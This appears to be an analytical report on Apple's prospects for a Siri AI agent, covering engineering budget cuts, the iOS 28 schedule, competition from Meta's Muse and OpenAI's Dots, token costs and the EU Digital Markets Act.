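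It is less clear what releasing products when they are ready would mean for software. Apple still seems to be planning iOS 28 around WWDC in June and a release in September. The principle would suit an agent, because Apple could add it in a later update once it worked instead of rushing it into the September version. It would also give Federighi a good argument for delaying an agent that, for example, mishandled one refund in ten.

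### The cut in AI budgets

In October, Apple cut some engineers' daily spending limit for AI models from $300 to $200. It was planning further cuts for some engineering teams, possibly to $100. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, attributes these figures to unnamed sources. Some teams have a limit of $25, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026).

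Apple cut its engineers' AI budgets to control costs. *Apple cuts AI budgets for engineers to rein in rising costs* (Kitson, 2026) and Bloomberg both give this explanation, and Bloomberg presents the cut as part of a wider effort to save money. That fits Ternus's plan for smaller budget increases in 2027. None of these accounts suggests that Apple thinks the tools don't work. Bloomberg reports that Apple still wants to put AI at the center of its operations and is encouraging employees to use it more.

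An engineer who spent $300 on AI on each of 230 working days would cost Apple $69,000 a year in AI use. At $200 a day the figure is $46,000, and at $100 it is $23,000. These are upper limits, since few people reach a daily cap every day, but the total could still be large because Apple employs many engineers.

This conflicts to some extent with Ternus's demand for speed. A daily cap doesn't affect an engineer who spends $80 a day, but it restricts those who run several coding agents at once, and they may be the people who save the most time with AI. The cut also came when, by the calendar above, engineers would have been in the first stage's six weeks of coding, from 14 September to 25 October. If better coding tools made that schedule possible, Apple probably reduced access to them when engineers were relying on them most.

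Engineers who need a larger AI budget can get exceptions, according to *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned* (Levytam, 2026). Apple also encourages staff to use cheaper models or AI that runs on their own devices. An engineer doesn't need the most expensive model to rename a variable or write a simple test, so some of the savings shouldn't slow development.

The current $200 limit therefore seems to slow only a few people, and only slightly. A $100 limit would be more serious, particularly if managers were slow to grant exceptions. The reports don't say whether the Siri team is affected, and Apple could easily exempt the engineers working on something Ternus wants quickly.

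Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, thinks Apple should go in the opposite direction. In a post quoted by Prior, he wrote that the company should "redo its entire software team" with people used to "software factories", presumably meaning teams that have AI write most of their code. Replacing every engineer in the middle of iOS 28 is unlikely to get it finished sooner, but Tan is right that Apple can't expect the full benefit of AI coding tools while it rations them.

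### Which changes are connected with the agent

Federighi's control of Siri and the foundation models has the clearest connection to the agent plan, because any Siri agent would need both. Apple itself has documented this arrangement, but it dates from 2025, when the company was trying to deliver the personalized Siri it had promised the year before. It therefore isn't evidence that Apple was already preparing an agent.

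Rockwell's possible departure would affect the agent, though it is not part of Apple's plan for it. Gurman first reported it in April, five months before Ternus became chief executive, so it should not be read as a reaction to Ternus's impatience, though that may have given Rockwell more to consider.

The new schedule may not be connected to the agent. MacDailyNews linked the two in its summary of the newsletter, and mobiFlip presents the schedule as a change under the new chief executive. However, the longer coding period applied to every feature of iOS 28, and Gurman named none of them. The longer period also seems to have started two weeks after Ternus took office, whereas Kolacz places his meeting with Federighi in the weeks before the newsletter, so Apple had probably settled on the schedule before the meeting.

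There is no evidence that the September reorganization and the AI budget cuts are directly connected. Ternus wanted more from every product group, and Apple cut the budgets to save money. The reorganization could still bring an agent sooner by pushing teams to deliver faster, while the cuts could delay it by making some of their tools scarcer.

Unlike these changes, the November job listings are directly about an agent, and their timing suggests that the agent won't be in the first version of iOS 28. Apple was due to start finalizing features on 9 November, a week before it advertised for a senior manager to lead work on a computer-using agent. It had already advertised other agent jobs in May and August, but whoever takes the November job will probably arrive after Apple has chosen most of what it will show in June.

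## Whether a 2027 release would be soon enough

If the agent misses the first version of iOS 28, users will get it at the end of 2027 at the earliest, about 15 months after Muse and Dots. Gurman thinks this delay could hurt Apple. He told Bloomberg Businessweek on 20 November that "people are going to spend the next year building habitual relationships" with ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Tasks and Muse, and he expects those relationships to be hard to undo (Scott, 2026, *Rival AI Habit Formation Poses Longer-Term Threat To Apple*). His view that Apple is slow is well supported, but there is less evidence that users won't come back.

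### Yearly releases and weekly updates

Apple shows its main software features in June and releases them in September. If engineers finish a feature in October, users may wait eleven months for it. For features finished at random times, the average wait is six months with a yearly release and three and a half days with a weekly one. Meta and OpenAI can update their agents at any time because the software runs mostly on their own servers.

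Within two weeks of launching Muse, Meta had added a Mac app and let outside developers connect their services, according to *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (ClawBeat, 2026). OpenAI introduced Dots a week later, and *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots* (Oreskovic, 2026) presented it as a response to Meta. Apple took seven weeks to open Siri AI to all developers.

Gurman estimated that Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together may have released 20 to 30 AI features in a single week, about as many as Apple might release in a year. That averages five to eight per company, though the count depends heavily on what he considers a feature. He attributes Apple's slower pace to the way it operates, and says that keeping up would take a "gigantic shakeup". *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (Chawake, 2026) also identifies the slow release cycle as the problem.

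Apple no longer holds every new feature for its yearly September release. It added languages to Siri AI in October and is expanding Siri's control of apps with iOS 27.3. Apple could improve an agent the same way after launch. The yearly cycle matters more for the first version, which probably needs deep changes to iOS so that Siri can resume a task by itself. Apple's research and development costs rose 32% in a year, to $11.73 billion in the September quarter, but money alone won't shorten the release cycle.

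### Munster's warning

Prior reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management calls personalized agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". Munster estimates that about 20 million people worldwide already rely on them and that the number could reach a billion within a few years. Prior doesn't explain how he arrived at either figure or how often someone has to use an agent to count as relying on it.

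ClawBeat estimates that Muse had 642,000 daily users on American phones 12 days after the launch. Munster's estimate of 20 million is 31 times as large, but it covers every agent in every country, and he made it several weeks later. The two estimates are compatible, though ClawBeat's does little to confirm Munster's.

To reach a billion in four years, the number of users would have to multiply by 50, or by about 2.7 each year. This is possible, since ChatGPT gained 1.2 billion weekly users in its first four years, but an agent that works all day costs more to give away than a chatbot.

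Agents threaten Apple because they come between the user and other companies. Azhar (2026) worries in *Your agent, whose interests?* that successful agents will stand between people and everything they buy. Mendes (2026) reports in *BofA America says Meta’s Muse highlights a new risk* that Bank of America made a similar point about Apple's services revenue. For example, Apple can take a commission when someone buys a subscription in an iPhone app, but it gets nothing if an agent buys the same subscription on the publisher's website.

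Apple earns fees from its AI competitors. It collected $900 million from generative AI apps in 2025, three-quarters of it from ChatGPT, according to AppMagic data in Wccftech's *Apple Continues To Tax AI, All Set To Collect Over $1 Billion*. But its Services business took in $31.57 billion in the September quarter alone, so these fees wouldn't make up for a serious loss elsewhere.

The larger danger is to iPhone sales. If Muse stores someone's preferences, accounts and unfinished tasks on Meta's servers, that person can switch to an Android phone without losing them. The iPhone would then have to compete more on its hardware.

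Munster used to be much calmer about this. In May 2025 he said it would take "more than a great phone from OpenAI" to make Apple's customers leave (quoted in Benzinga, *Apple faces first serious threat in 20 years*). That November he argued that no other company had made meaningful progress with personalized AI on devices (MacDailyNews, *Even if the next Siri is a miss, Apple still has time*, 2025). In June 2026 he gave much the same reason for thinking Apple had "two-plus years" (MacDailyNews, *Apple likely still has two-plus years to get Siri AI right*, 2026).

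Muse came out three months later, so Munster had good reason to change his mind. Even so, an agent released at the end of 2027 would meet his earlier deadline of mid-2028, two years from June 2026. MacDailyNews thought at the time that Apple had only about a year.

Deepwater manages investments, so Munster has a professional interest in technology shares. Prior doesn't disclose whether the firm owns stock in Apple or its competitors. In December 2025 Munster predicted that Apple's shares would do best among the big American technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven, according to Webull's *Tim Cook's AI Reset Will Pay Off, Gene Munster Says*. As of early November 2026, he was right. A warning from someone who has been optimistic about Apple is a little more persuasive than one from a habitual critic, but that doesn't make the figure of a billion any more certain.

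### Is an agent harder to leave than a phone?

Gurman compares leaving an agent to leaving everything a customer has stored with Apple. At first, an agent is much easier to leave. Changing phones usually means buying a new one, but a Muse user could try a Siri agent for free if Apple included it with the iPhone. The user could let both agents read the same mailbox for a month before choosing one.

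The difficulty grows as the agent learns. Azhar quotes the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 that an agent "acquires its competence by learning from the user". Suppose the shopper moves the refund request from Muse to Siri on the eleventh day. Siri could learn from the emails that the shop owes $120 and wants proof of postage, but it wouldn't find the instruction to refuse a voucher, because the shopper gave that to Muse.

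To move one refund request from Muse to Siri, the shopper only has to repeat a sentence. Someone with thirty standing tasks and a year of corrections would have much more to explain, and Siri might make mistakes that Muse had stopped making. But most of this information is text, which is easier to move than a library of 40,000 photos. The user could ask Muse to list its open tasks and what it has learned, then give the list to Siri, and Apple would be wise to make this easy.

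Apple also starts with information that a new agent has to ask for. Many iPhones hold years of messages, photos and calendar entries, and Munster himself argued in June that "Apple has the context". Siri might learn from an old message what a friend likes to eat, but it won't learn there how polite the owner wants it to be with a shop.

We don't yet know how many people will keep using agents, since Muse is only three months old. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, Siegler (2026) thinks that agents that make suggestions will attract users but keep them only if they remain useful. He notes that early enthusiasm for OpenClaw, another personal agent, faded within months. If people give up on agents this readily, a late release would hurt Apple less, though Apple would have the same trouble keeping Siri's users.

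Munster's own figures suggest that few Apple customers will have formed the habit of using agents by the end of 2027. If the number of agent users grows at a steady percentage rate from 20 million to a billion over four years, it will reach roughly 60 million by then, or about 90 million if the growth takes only three years. Munster put the number of Apple users at 1.7 billion in May 2025, so even if every agent user were an Apple customer, they would make up at most around 5% of Apple's users.

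These people would matter disproportionately, because they are probably the most willing to pay for an agent and the most likely to recommend one. Apple might never win many of them back. But a Siri agent released in late 2027 could still be the first agent most iPhone owners use. If the release slipped to late 2029, the same growth would bring the number of agent users to hundreds of millions, and this argument would no longer hold.

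### What Apple's control of the iPhone is worth

According to Scott, Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices, and Siri receives 2.5 billion requests a day. That is about one per device on average, so many owners must use Siri rarely or never. People are much more likely to try an agent that is already installed on their device, but that doesn't mean they will trust it with a bank account.

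Many of the devices also can't run Siri AI. Counterpoint Research's *Apple has shipped over 450 million Apple Intelligence capable iPhones* predates the new Siri, so the number of suitable phones is higher now. IDC (2026), a market research firm, sees the older phones as an opportunity because their owners would have to upgrade to use it. Even without upgrades, Apple could reach a large audience quickly. If the owners of a tenth of those 450 million phones tried a Siri agent, it would have 45 million users, more than twice Munster's current total for all agents.

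EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* forecasts that Siri will pass Gemini in voice assistant users in 2027, perhaps because people trust Apple and because its hardware and software work well together. The forecast is encouraging for Apple but is weak evidence about agents, since someone who sets a timer by voice counts as a voice assistant user.

Apple's control of permissions is a stronger advantage. Sacra's *Apple could ban cross-app agents* argues that the winning agent on the iPhone may be the one Apple approves, even if users prefer another. Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand* says that access to personal information gives a trusted platform a "massive advantage".

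Thompson (2026) writes in *Apple and a Hacker's Future* that he was happy with Apple's restrictions for years, but that with AI they feel like limitations. After Apple revised its Mac permissions, Stratechery's *Product Management* index summarized his view of the changes as "they don't fix the agent problem". People who find Apple's restrictions irritating enough may do more of their work through agents in the cloud, where Apple has much less control.

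Amazon quickly blocked Muse, a competing agent, from its site, citing data security, according to ClawBeat. It could also refuse a Siri agent by blocking it on the website and declaring no actions for it to use in the app. The agent's success would therefore depend on shops and banks as well as on Apple.

Apple has often entered a market late and done well. Founder Collective's *Why Doesn't Apple Own AI?* gives smartwatches and AirPods as examples. The watch is quite a good precedent, because Apple used its control of the iPhone to make its own watch work better with the phone than rival watches could, and it could do the same for an agent. But someone choosing a first smartwatch has nothing to transfer from an old one, and a rival's watch doesn't learn its owner's habits the way Muse does. Founder Collective also suggests that Apple's strengths may not suit AI.

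So far, customers have shown little sign of leaving. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter article *Apple’s Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds* that revenue rose 12% to $114.5 billion in the September quarter. But Muse was available for less than a month of that quarter, so the result can't show how Apple will do against agents.

### The cost of an agent that never stops

AI companies measure the work their models do in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bank of America estimates that a typical agent request on an iPhone would use about 1,900 tokens and a heavy one between 3,000 and 12,000, according to the Miami Herald. For the 2030 financial year, the bank assumes 1.36 billion users making ten requests a day at 2,000 tokens per request, or 9.9 quadrillion tokens a year.

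Each of those users would need 140,000 tokens a week. Muse's free plan reportedly allows about 100 million, roughly 700 times as much. Few people will use the whole allowance, and the bank weights its tokens in some way, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the bank's estimate is better suited to an assistant that answers requests than to an agent that works for days.

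For the refund, the cost depends mainly on how often the agent checks for updates. Suppose each check uses 5,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, both invented round numbers. An agent that checked every hour for two weeks would use 1.68 million tokens and cost $1.68. If it checked only for new emails and deadlines, and did so ten times, it would cost five cents. For 100 million refunds, Apple would pay $168 million with hourly checks and $5 million with ten checks each. Apple can also run simple checks on the phone, which avoids the server cost.

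Apple could extend the daily limits it already applies to some AI features to standing tasks, with a few tasks free and more for iCloud+ subscribers. Bank of America assumes a $15-a-month plan called Apple Intelligence Pro, which Apple has not announced. The bank's main forecast is 50 to 75 million subscribers, which would bring in $9 billion to $13.5 billion a year.

A subscription would make it harder for Apple to catch up. An iPhone owner might try a free Siri agent out of curiosity, but would compare one that costs $180 a year with the free version of Muse. Offering the agent free could reduce Apple's profit margins, as Scott warns. A small allowance of free use seems the best compromise, provided it is large enough for someone to finish a refund.

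### How European rules could change the competition

The Digital Markets Act could remove part of Apple's advantage in the European Union. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. For a Siri agent, those might include Find Payment, the search index and permission to resume work in the background. If Muse had them too, Siri would have to use them better than Muse to win.

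The law allows measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the operating system. Prompt injection gives Apple a serious argument for such measures. But it threatens Siri too, so Apple would find it easier to justify rules for all agents, such as requiring confirmation before sending a bank statement, than a rule that blocked other companies' agents.

Apple could also hold the agent back from Europe, as it has done with Siri AI on the iPhone. This would preserve its advantage elsewhere but leave European users to Muse and Dots. Even if the two sides reach an agreement on Siri AI in 2027, they may have to negotiate again over an agent that needs more access. Releasing it without an agreement would be risky, since the law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $48 billion based on Apple's $479 billion for the 2026 financial year.

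### Dates to watch

Apple has not given a date for the agent, but its other software should provide some evidence before the end of 2027. The months below are based on Apple's usual calendar, its developer timetable and the dates in Gurman's reports.

| When | What should happen | Good sign for the agent | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | Siri AI's preview with other companies' apps reaches users | Banks and large shops declare useful actions | Few major apps take part, or Siri often picks the wrong action |
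| June 2027 | Apple shows iOS 28 at WWDC and gives developers a beta | Siri can resume a task hours later without a new command | Apple shows only more actions that users have to request |
| September 2027 | Apple releases iOS 28 | Standing tasks are included, or Apple gives a date for them | Apple postpones functions it showed in June |
| End of 2027 | The earliest reported date for the agent | The public can use it, even for only a few tasks | Apple limits it to developers or the Mac |

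June will be the most informative of these dates, but after the long wait for the Siri that Apple promised in 2024, the beta will be better evidence than the presentation. A developer could test the new Siri by giving it a small overnight task, such as watching for a shop's reply, and checking in the morning whether it had done anything.
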